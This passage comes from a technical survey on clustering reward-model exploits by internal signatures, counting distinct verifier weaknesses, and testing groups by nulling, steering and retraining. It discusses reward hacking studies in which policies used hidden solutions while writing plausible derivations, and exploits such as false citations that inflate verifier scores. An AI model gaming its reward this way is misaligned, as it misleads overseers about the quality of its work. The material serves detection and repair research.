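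The other studies do not provide such a test either. Song and colleagues set all the selected features to the same value together, which treats them as a single fault. Riggs and Brinkmann removed features for particular behaviours, but did not check whether removing those behind one exploit also disabled another. Shi and colleagues studied preferences about safety, as did Zhang and colleagues, and neither group collected exploits to sort. More recently, in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues applied SAEs to a related fault, aiming to detect and reduce unstable preferences. The work so far is good evidence that some features are linked to exploits and that editing them can change scores, but it does not show how many weaknesses those features represent.

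The same tools can produce a signature for each exploit, consisting of its shares Δfᵢ(w·dᵢ) or the gradient version at earlier layers. Storing the changes in feature activity and the unexplained part w·Δe with the signature helps. If half of an exploit's gain is in the error term, it may have little in common with another exploit whose shares match.

Split features can instead make similar exploits look unrelated. Suppose one exploit activates only feature 1 and another only feature 2, and the two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The exploits' lists of shares don't overlap, although both exploits move the activation in nearly the same direction. Comparing the rebuilt shifts Σ Δfᵢdᵢ as well reveals the relationship, because their cosine similarity is also 0.9. A second SAE trained on the same activations may divide them into different features, so a group is more credible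 if it appears with both SAEs.

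## Turning signatures into groups and counting them

To group exploits by their signatures, researchers have to decide what a signature should contain, how to scale it, how to measure similarity, which clustering algorithm to run, how many groups to accept and what to call them. Each choice can change the number of weaknesses they report.

### Four exploits, two groupings

Suppose a set of exploits changes three features of a reward model: citation (weight 2.0 in the score), agreement with the user (1.5), and length (0.1). As before, a feature's contribution to the gain is its change times its weight.

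| Exploit | Changes (citation, agreement, length) | Contributions to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0, 3.0 | 2.00, 0, 0.30 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.80, 0.15, 0.02 |
| C | 0, 1.0, 3.0 | 0, 1.50, 0.30 |
| D | 0, 1.1, 0.1 | 0, 1.65, 0.01 |

The raw changes group A with C, the other long answer (cosine similarity 0.90, compared with 0.51 for B), although length accounts for only 0.3 of A's 2.3 points. The contributions group A with B, the other answer that gained from a citation (0.99, compared with 0.03 for C). Both are worth computing because when they disagree, the feature responsible, here length, is probably one that the controls should have matched.

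A signature can also be a list of the model parts that carried the effect. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) clusters such lists at three levels of detail: the attention heads and MLPs involved, the connections between them, and the channel within each connection. Coarse lists can make unrelated exploits look alike, since the same parts in late layers contribute to nearly every score. Very detailed lists may overlap so little that each exploit forms its own group.

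### Scaling and similarity

Analysts often divide every feature by its standard deviation before clustering, so that no feature dominates because of its units. Doing this to the contributions cancels the weights, because doubling a feature's weight also doubles the standard deviation of its contribution. In the example, A's similarity is then 0.75 with B and 0.51 with C, with or without the weights. Contributions are already all in points of score, so they don't need this step.

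A different operation scales each exploit's whole signature to length 1. This removes the size of the gain and keeps the mix of features, which is also what cosine similarity compares. K-means, the most common clustering algorithm, divides the points into a chosen number of groups, K, so that the squared distances to each group's mean are as small as possible. With K = 2, it groups the raw changes as {A, C} and {B, D} before scaling, but as {A, B, C} and {D} after scaling. It groups the contributions as {A, B} and {C, D} both times.

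Scaling signatures to length 1 also magnifies noise. An exploit that gained 0.05 points counts as much as one that gained 5, even though rewriting errors may account for most of the weaker exploit's signature. Researchers can form the groups from exploits above a minimum gain, then assign the weaker ones to the nearest group.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers first clustered explanations in this way to find shortcuts in image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier trained on a well-known photo dataset. About a fifth of the horse pictures contained a copyright tag from the same online archive, and nobody had noticed the tags for years. For each picture, they computed a relevance map, which divides the classifier's score for "horse" among the pixels. They then reduced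 each map to a 20 × 20 grid and clustered the maps with a method they called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

SpRAy links each map to its nearest neighbours and builds the matrix

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and D lists how many links each map has. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links, so the researchers looked for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap. (They used a normalised version of L, which makes datasets of different sizes comparable.)

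The researchers identified four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright tag in the remaining two. Cutting out the tag weakened the classification, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal these groups. SpRAy also showed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by eye.

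The two copyright groups differ in whether the picture is portrait or landscape, which changes where the tag appears. They are surely one shortcut, which SpRAy counted twice because the maps record position. A signature that lists contributions token by token would split exploits in the same way, by where the false citation appears in the answer. Summing each feature's contributions over all tokens avoids this.

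Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has too many classes for anyone to inspect the eigenvalues of each. They computed several clusterings for every class and ranked the classes by how far apart the clusters were relative to their spread. The ranking suggests which classes to check for shortcuts, but a person still has to check them. Later versions cluster relevance inside the network instead of over the pixels. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), these also need a person to judge whether an unusual cluster reflects a valid strategy. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to brain scans.

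Other researchers clustered data from inside language models. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) took the gradient of the model's error on each predicted token and grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate similar mechanisms. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) did the same with activations, gradients or both, and called evaluating such clusters "an important open problem". *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used a related measure and found that clusters from a model with 14 million parameters persisted in larger ones, though nobody has demonstrated the method on frontier models.

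### Choosing an algorithm and a number of groups

There is no standard algorithm for grouping signatures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that even Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for preferring spectral clustering. In practice, the algorithms differ mainly in how they treat exploits that don't fit any group. K-means assigns every exploit to a group anyway. HDBSCAN groups only the exploits in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned, which suits a collection with many one-off exploits but may discard small families.

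Both methods put an exploit into at most one group, even if it uses two weaknesses. For example, suppose a fifth exploit, E, adds a citation and agrees with the user, with contributions (2.0, 1.5, 0). Its similarity is 0.79 with A and 0.59 with C, so K-means would place it with the citation exploits, and the grouping would not show the 1.5 points it gained from agreement. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* acknowledges that its assumption of one mechanism per token is probably unrealistic. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes the related objection that clustering gradients does not break them into parts.

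One alternative is an SAE with a very small dictionary, which *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used to sort sentences from language models' reasoning. The dictionary size sets the number of mechanisms, and the number of features that can be active at once sets how many mechanisms a sentence can combine. An SAE like this, trained on the exploits' signatures, could describe E as part citation and part agreement. The researchers would still have to choose the dictionary size and the number of active features.

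The eigengap is one way to choose the number of groups, but it can be ambiguous. For the horse pictures, there were visible gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue. Another common measure is the silhouette. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average silhouette near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and an average near 0 means that they touch or overlap. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped benchmark tasks mainly by which language models failed them, and found 25 clusters with an average silhouette of only 0.119. It then shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times and got no comparable value, which it takes as evidence that the structure is real.

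This test was too easy to pass because the cluster labels stayed fixed while the data changed. A clustering algorithm fits its labels to the data, including its chance patterns, so those labels will fit shuffled data badly even if the original clusters arose by chance. Researchers could instead shuffle each feature's contributions across exploits, rerun the clustering on each shuffled set, and compare the new silhouette scores with the original. Repeating the clustering with different random seeds is also useful if the measure of agreement between runs corrects for chance.

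The exploits may also not form clear groups. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traced the causes of 57 language-model failures on coding, mathematics and instruction-following tasks, and found no cleanly separated clusters along any single structural property. The sample was small and each property was considered separately, so this doesn't rule out groups that depend on several properties. But K-means would still have divided these failures into K groups, so its output alone doesn't show that clear groups exist.

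Researchers can test their procedure on cases where they know the right answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples from several tasks, clustered them without using the task labels, and added the labels afterwards. No cluster mixed two tasks, but some tasks split into several clusters. In GPT-2, prompts that mentioned two people fell into a different cluster from prompts of the same task that mentioned three. Researchers could run a similar test on a verifier by mixing examples of several planted exploits whose causes they know. If the procedure splits one planted exploit by an irrelevant detail, it will probably also overcount unknown exploits.

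### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed use of clustering against reward hacking. Its method analyzes the policy, the model that writes the answers, and not the verifier. In the paper's mathematics and coding experiments, the verifier was an automatic check of the final answer or the code, not a learned model. The study is therefore evidence that internal signatures can separate exploits from honest answers, but it is not evidence about weaknesses inside a verifier.

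The researchers trained small models on tasks with a loophole. In the mathematics and coding tasks, the prompt contained the solution in disguise, for example as a problem number. In a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the loophole was that a model could guess. A model that used the loophole often still wrote a plausible derivation, so its text revealed little about the exploit.

To compute a fingerprint, they first chose the five layers that changed the activations most, and attached an adapter to each. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can train while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a prompt x and an answer y, the researchers computed how the adapters' weights φ would have to change to make the answer more or less likely:

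g = ∇φ L, where L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

The result is still very long, so they multiplied it by a fixed random matrix M to reduce it to 1,024 numbers, then scaled it to length 1:

F = Mg / ‖Mg‖

A random projection like this roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so similar gradients still have similar fingerprints. On the logic questions, using only five layers was also more accurate than attaching adapters to every layer.

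They then ran K-means with K = 2. To find out which group contained the hacks, they had GPT-5.3 inspect the 16 answers closest to the centre of each group, without telling it what the loophole was. They labelled the group with more honest answers as clean, then scored all the remaining answers by how close they were to each centre.

The researchers checked the results by swapping the hidden solution for a wrong one. They labelled the model's answer honest if it was still correct, and a hack if it was correct only with the right hint. For the logic questions, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks that the method flagged. The method scored around 0.8 on the logic and coding tasks. The best alternative, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give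 the answer, reached about 0.6. A language model that read the reasoning reached about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on code.

On mathematics, the study also compared fingerprints with other signatures clustered in the same way:

| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Activations from the same layers | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
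| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Text embeddings are vectors that summarise what a text is about. Both internal signatures did better than text embeddings until step 20, when 92% of answers were hacks. K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, so it probably split the hacks in two instead of isolating the few honest answers. A verifier with one very common exploit and several rare ones could cause the same failure. F1 values are hard to interpret when the classes are so unequal, so the differences between methods tested on the same answers are more informative. At step 20, for example, a rule that labelled every answer a hack would have an F1 of 0.96 for detecting hacks.

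F1 depended on both the algorithm and the number of groups, and which mattered more varied from case to case. On mathematics at step 10, K-means had an F1 of 0.75 with two groups, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four. Two other algorithms scored slightly above 0.75 with four groups, while HDBSCAN and two versions of spectral clustering scored only 0.57. On the logic questions, a third group of fingerprints appeared by step 25, and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.77 because K-means was still set to find two. The third group could be a second way of cheating or of answering honestly.

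Labelling by inspection identified the clean group correctly but overstated its share of honest answers. On the coding task, GPT-5.3 judged at least 94% of the inspected answers in that group to be honest, while the hint-swapping test put the share at only 55% to 59%. In the hacking group, the test put the honest share at 9% to 10%. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to a lenient judge. Another likely reason is that answers near the centre of a group are purer than the rest.

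The fingerprints were still accurate enough to improve training. The researchers took a partly corrupted model, sampled answers that had passed the check, and fine-tuned the model on those that the fingerprints marked as clean. In mathematics, accuracy without the loophole rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% with the best rival filter and 32.0% with random selection. A model trained without the loophole from the start reached 48.4%. In coding, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 23.3%, while both other filters reduced it. On the logic questions, it rose from 45.6% to 53.5%.

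A version for verifiers would attach the adapters to the verifier, replace L with the verifier's score, and subtract the matched control's gradient from the exploit's. It would also need more than two groups, since the aim is to tell exploits apart, not just detect them.

### Naming the groups

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups, which people or language models then name. The names are less likely to be wrong when the signature consists of contributions from named features, because the group's average signature already shows which features produced the gain. With gradients or raw activations, whoever names the group has to read the exploits and guess at a name.

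Reading only a group's typical exploits can lead to a name that is too broad. If every exploit in a group contains a reference, "rewards references" seems right, even if the verifier reacts only to references to journals. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a tool for finding failures of language models, therefore selects two kinds of evidence for each group: central failures, and failures at the edge of the group paired with the most similar cases that the model handled correctly. For a verifier, the failed attempts kept as a comparison set can serve as the correctly handled cases. If the successful exploits cite journals and the most similar failed attempts cite blogs, the name should mention journals.

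*ADAG* (2026) groups the internal parts of a language model instead of its inputs. It gives each group two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of what it contributes to the output. A label for a group of exploits could have the same two parts, for example "journal references in medical answers; raises the score by about two points". Either part may be wrong, and each can be tested in its own way.

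### How many mechanisms there are

The plain number of groups treats a group of 500 exploits and a group of 5 alike. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they often use the exponential of the entropy. If pᵢ is the proportion of exploits in group i, the effective number of mechanisms is

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that an effective number of h means a population is as diverse as one with h equally common species. Eight equally common surface types therefore have an effective number of 8. If grouping the same exploits by signature gives three groups with proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 and the effective number is about 2.2.

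Three groups may still need three repairs, not two, and the smallest group could be the most harmful. The effective number also depends on how researchers collected the exploits. If the attacker had repeated its most common exploit more often, making the proportions 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the effective number would be 1.5 for the same three weaknesses. It is best used to compare collections gathered in the same way, for instance before and after retraining, and researchers should report it together with the plain count.

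The count needs a rule for exploits that fit no group. If the last ten of 100 exploits are one-off cases instead of a group, counting each as its own mechanism raises the result from 2.2 to 2.8. The result also depends on the formula. The inverse Simpson index, 1/Σpᵢ², gives more weight to common groups than the entropy formula does, and yields 1.9 instead of 2.2 for the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) measured the variety of 73 website designs and, for the same grouping, got 8.0 with the entropy formula and 6.0 with the inverse Simpson index.

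All these formulas treat two groups as completely different, even if their signatures are close. *The Vendi Score* (2022) removes the need for groups by working from similarities. Put the similarity of every pair of exploits into a matrix K, with ones on the diagonal, divide by the number of exploits n, and compute the eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

V ranges from 1, when all exploits are identical, to n, when none resemble each other. With cosine similarity, V for exploits A to D is 2.7 on the raw changes and 2.1 on the contributions. The second value is close to the number of mechanisms built into the example, which is two, and calculating it doesn't require choosing K. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this approach to the inverse Simpson index and other measures.

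An effective number should be reported with a margin of error. The usual method, drawing exploits at random with replacement, creates duplicates, which make the collection look less diverse than it is. *One Tool, One Taste?* avoided this by leaving sites out instead. Its similarity-based score was 12.0. Repeatedly drawing 66 of the 73 sites gave a range of 11.0 to 12.8, while the jackknife method gave a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 15.0. A difference of one or two between two counts of weaknesses may therefore be due to sampling error.

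The choice of layer can matter more than the sampling. The two invented exploits described above have a similarity of 0.9 in a late layer, which gives a V of 1.2, and 0.04 in an earlier layer, which gives a V of 2.0.

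## Testing whether a group shares one weakness

Similar signatures suggest that a group of exploits shares a weakness. To test this, researchers have to change the verifier's internals and see which exploits stop working. They can remove a direction fitted to the group, add that direction to the activations for clean answers, or retrain the verifier on some of the group's exploits and try the others. Each test also needs exploits from outside the group and correctly scored answers, to check that the intervention hasn't disabled the whole verifier.

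### Nulling a group's direction

Let p be a direction of length 1 that researchers have fitted to some of the group's exploits, for instance their mean difference from the controls. Nulling replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (p·h)p

which has no component along p. At the vector that feeds a linear reward head, this changes an exploit's gain from w·Δh to

Δr′ = w·Δh − (p·Δh)(w·p)

In the toy verifier with w = (1, 1), exploit A shifts h by (2, 0) and exploit B shifts it by (0, 2), so each raises the score by 2. Nulling A's direction, (1, 0), reduces A's gain to 0 and leaves B's at 2. This correctly separates two exploits that share only their effect on the score.

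But suppose a clustering algorithm wrongly groups equal numbers of A and B together. The group's mean difference is then (1, 1), which is the readout direction w. Nulling it reduces both gains to 0, so the false group passes the test. Randomly splitting the exploits into fitting and testing sets doesn't help, because both sets contain both kinds. It is safer to fit the direction to one surface type in the group, such as false citations, and test it on another, such as claims of expert approval. Researchers should also check that good answers still score higher than bad ones. In this example they would not, because nulling w gives every answer the same score.

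If nulling the direction doesn't make exploits of the second surface type less effective, the direction may be a poor estimate, or the verifier may carry the same information along other directions, as Jain and colleagues found for the ingratiating style. Researchers should therefore first check that nulling the direction stops new exploits of the type they fitted it to. If it doesn't, its failure on other types is uninformative.

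Setting a component to zero can also create an activation that the verifier never normally produces. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) got better benchmark results when they replaced the values of individual neurons (single entries of the activations) with medians instead of zeros. The choice of replacement value can affect the ranking of answers when the edit is made in an earlier layer, but not at a linear head, where a fixed value along p adds the same constant to every score.

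### Steering clean answers

In the second test, researchers shift the matched controls' activations along the group's direction by about as much as the exploits shifted them, then compare the increase in score with the increase from the exploits.

The average Δh has to be added to the controls before the last layer. At a linear head, adding it raises the controls' average score by exactly the exploits' average gain, whether or not the exploits share a weakness. In an earlier layer, the score rises only if the remaining layers convert the shift into a higher score, so the test can fail. To test a group, researchers can add the direction from one surface type to the controls of another and compare the effect with that of directions from other groups and random directions, as in the swap control that Xu and colleagues ran. Others have used a similar test on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model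 to break its own rules.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* is a good example to follow for the controls, although it did not study verifiers. For each type of misleading cue, the researchers computed the mean difference in activations between runs where the model gave in to the cue and runs where it resisted. They then subtracted this direction on the held-out dataset, at a strength that kept at least 90% of correct answers correct. This restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where the cue had changed it, depending on the model. Subtracting a random direction at the same strength restored under 5%.

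The directions clearly matter, but most of the errors remained at this strength. A group can beat the random control by a wide margin even if its direction explains only a small part of what its exploits do.

### Retraining on part of a group

In the third test, researchers fine-tune the verifier on some of the group's exploits, for instance on pairs where it should score a sound answer above the exploit. They then measure how much the remaining exploits, and exploits in other groups, still raise the verifier's score. Retraining can change any weight in the verifier, so this test shows whether one repair works across the group but gives little evidence about the internal path the exploits use.

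If every citation in the training data is false, the verifier may start to penalise all citations, so the data should include good answers with real citations. The verifier may also memorise the wording of the training examples, which is another reason to test on a different surface type. Fine-tuning on any set of hard cases could also make the verifier stricter in general. To check for this, researchers can retrain a second copy on the same number of exploits from another group.

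*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found that balancing the retraining data across hand-defined classes of attack cut one judge's error rate on unseen attacks from 32% to 10%, but made no real difference for two others. The classes were based on the attacks' surface form, not the judges' internals, so the result doesn't test groups formed from signatures.

### Reading the results together

Here are invented results for two candidate groups. Group 1 contains false citations and claims of expert approval, and Group 2 contains a confident tone and long lists. Each surface type's "partner" is the other type in its group. The nulling and retraining columns list how much of the exploits' original gain remains. The steering column lists how much of that gain the partner's direction reproduces on clean answers.

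| Exploits tested | Null partner's direction | Null other group's directions | Steer with partner's direction | Retrain on partner | Retrain on other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: False citations | 10% | 95% | 85% | 15% | 95% |
| 1: Expert approval | 15% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 2: Confident tone | 90% | 95% | 15% | 85% | 95% |
| 2: Long lists | 95% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The results support the claim that group 1 shares one weakness. Interventions that stop false citations also stop claims of expert approval, and interventions on the other group affect neither. The results refute the same claim for group 2, provided that nulling each exploit type's own direction stops that type. Nulling the direction for long lists leaves 90% of the gain from a confident tone, and retraining on lists removes only slightly more. Researchers should split group 2, even if its signatures cluster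 tightly.

Real results will often be mixed. If the nulling and retraining columns are all low, including those for the other group, the interventions are probably damaging the verifier in general. If retraining on the partner works but nulling its direction does not, the two exploits might be represented separately but share a fix, such as learning to give no credit for unsupported claims. If nulling works but retraining does not, the retrained verifier may have only memorised the wording of its examples.

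### Nulling biases in five reward models

The most thorough published use of nulling on reward models is a study by Fein and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They tested biases they had named in advance, rather than groups from a clustering algorithm, on five reward models. Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and build on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The other two are an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and the older DeBERTa model.

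For each bias, the researchers wrote pairs of answers with and without the property, and recorded the last hidden state h. The probe is the mean difference, scaled to length 1. To null several probes at once, they first made them perpendicular to each other, then computed

h_null = h − Σ α(pₖ·h)pₖ

where α sets the strength and was 1 in all but one experiment. With a linear head, this is the same as leaving h alone and replacing w with w − Σ α(w·pₖ)pₖ. The repair therefore amounts to a small edit of the head, and its success reveals nothing about how earlier layers detect the property.

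For the length test with padded mathematics solutions, the table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one of ordinary length:

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after nulling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
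| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Nulling brought the padded answers closer to the short ones in every model, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. It lowered accuracy on short answers by 3.7 points for DeBERTa and changed it by less than one point for the others. DeBERTa's drop to 46.6% is a successful repair, because the model could not distinguish correct short answers from incorrect ones and its high score on padded answers came from their length.

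Nulling worked most clearly on hedging. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered a model's accuracy by 9.4 to 30.6 points on average. After nulling, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The models still tended to prefer plain answers on questions they ranked correctly and mostly preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong, so nulling had not simply reversed the bias.

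A related experiment on stated confidence was less successful. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured how well each reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Nulling raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because the direction also carried useful information. Nulling at half strength left the Skywork-Llama-8B correlation at 0.35.

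Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in a list of options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. They count position bias among the biases that nulling reduces, but this overstates the effect for some models. On mathematics questions, nulling reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but left it almost unchanged for Skywork-Llama-8B (7.6 before, 7.7 after).

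### What nulling does to other answers

Nulling a bias is of little use if it makes the verifier much less accurate. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before nulling. It was still 70.1% after nulling the hedging direction, and it fell to 69.3% after nulling the length direction, the position direction, or all the biases together. Fein and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not meaningfully suffer, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The largest loss from nulling a single bias's directions was 2.3 points, for DeBERTa.

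Scores can change a lot while accuracy stays stable. In one of the Skywork models, nulling the hedging direction shrank the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. An unrelated exploit might also lose three quarters of its gain and still beat as many good answers as before. When testing groups, it therefore makes sense to divide each exploit's gain by the typical gap between good and bad answers, both before and after nulling.

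Fein and colleagues also used RewardBench 2 to check whether the length probe, fitted only to mathematics answers, worked on other text. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but rose slightly in the four newer models, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model. The researchers interpret the rise as undoing the newer models' penalty on long answers. That fits the mathematics results, but longer answers may also be better on this benchmark, so the correlation alone can't show whether the change was an improvement.

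In best-of-N selection, a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers to the same prompt, which tests its weaknesses harder than a fixed benchmark does. Fein and colleagues used 64 answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, nulling reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. After an adjustment for length, the answers selected with nulling beat those selected without it more than half the time for four reward models, but only 46.2% of the time for AllenAI's. The researchers fitted new probes to AlpacaEval answers, so this test doesn't show that the mathematics probe transfers.

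On mathematics problems, the average correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole increase came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, probably because length already had little influence on their choices.

### The biases that resisted

Nulling did not fix the models' tendency to agree with the user. On one set of questions, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut the model's agreement with right suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, nulling raised the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and cut its agreement with right ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

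The other supposedly resistant bias is model style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model, compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one pair of models. The researchers did not test whether nulling a style direction changes the rewards. They expect nulling to fail, plausibly, because style is mixed up with content and depends on the prompt.

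An appendix offers separate evidence for the two classes. The researchers trained a logistic regression to separate two kinds of answer by their activations, removed the direction it had found, and trained another on what was left. If one direction carries the whole difference, the first classifier should do well and the second should have an AUC near 0.5. These are the AUC ranges across the five reward models:

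| Difference | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong or right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Hedging fits the prediction well, and so does length, except in the smallest Skywork model, where the second classifier still reached 0.77. But style and position are both moderately easy to separate at first, and both fall close to chance after one direction is removed, so by this measure style doesn't belong in a different class from position.

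The agreement row compares agreeing with a wrong user to agreeing with a right one, whereas the probe separates agreement from disagreement. The low values mean the activations barely distinguish justified agreement from unjustified agreement. Agreement itself could still lie along a single direction, but nulling that direction would do damage because the verifier also uses it when the user is right.

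### The same repair does not imply the same cause

Fein and colleagues call the two classes low-complexity and high-complexity biases, and say the distinction describes which biases a linear correction can fix. This helps a developer choose a repair, but two biases in the same class need not have a common cause or share anything inside the verifier.

Nulling corrects both DeBERTa's preference for long answers and the newer models' overcorrection, although these opposite errors have different origins, because it removes both rewards and penalties for length. One cause could also produce some biases that nulling corrects and others that it doesn't. If human raters liked answers that sounded certain and agreed with them, a reward model trained on their choices might penalise hedging and reward agreement, and nulling would correct only the penalty on hedging.

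Length, hedging and position also each needed their own probes. The same type of repair is used for all three, but they would pass the nulling test as a group only if nulling one direction stopped them all. Fein and colleagues tested each probe on its own bias and on general accuracy. They did not report results such as how much of the hedging penalty remains after nulling length, which would show whether the two biases overlap.

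Shinoda and colleagues may have found a side effect of this kind. In two reward models, they selected neurons whose activity tracked length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks or bold text, and suppressed all five sets together. In the larger model, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2% on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, but fell from 75.6% to 74.9% on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks. Accuracy on the paragraph-break pairs also fell in the smaller model. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the interventions interact. The changes are small and may be noise, but suppressing one set at a time and measuring all five biases would show whether the sets interact.

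### A vector that changed too many verdicts

Work on self-preference shows that an intervention can succeed on almost every biased case without being specific to the bias. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Llama-3.1-8B chose between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which summary was better. Llama's verdicts were of three kinds: it wrongly chose its own summary, rightly chose its own, or rightly chose GPT-3.5's.

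The researchers built steering vectors in two ways. One was the mean difference between unbiased and biased verdicts, and the other came from an optimiser that searched for a vector that reversed biased verdicts. They did each with the authors' names shown and hidden, and compared the vectors with fine-tuning on examples of all three kinds. The table shows what share of verdicts changed:

| Intervention | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for the other |
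|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, names shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Mean difference, names hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, names shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, names hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A specific repair would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two. Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the undeserved votes, but the mean-difference vectors changed nearly as many deserved votes for the judge's own summary. The mean-difference vectors may mainly push the judge towards choosing the other summary, whether or not it is better, which is a simpler explanation than a nonlinear bias or one with several directions. These vectors came from activations that included the verdict, and every biased verdict chose the judge's own summary, so they would have this effect if most of the unbiased verdicts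 chose the other one. That would also explain why they changed few of the votes that had already gone to the other model.

Fine-tuning corrected only half as many biased votes but changed far fewer deserved ones. Memorisation may explain some of that stability, since the researchers describe training on all examples of the three kinds.

The panel may also have mislabelled many of the biased votes, which makes the 97% figure less impressive. When people checked the panel's decisions, they agreed with 80.2% overall but only 43.8% in the biased subset. In more than half of the cases in that subset, they apparently thought the judge had been right to choose its own summary. The study covers only one judge and one dataset.

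For a group of exploits, the second column corresponds to a set of answers that contain the same cue and deserve the credit. If nulling a citation direction stops false citations from earning credit but also removes the credit for accurate ones, it has disabled the verifier's response to citations in general. The false citations may still share a weakness, but the test can't distinguish it from the verifier's legitimate use of sources.

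### Testing against an attacker that adapts

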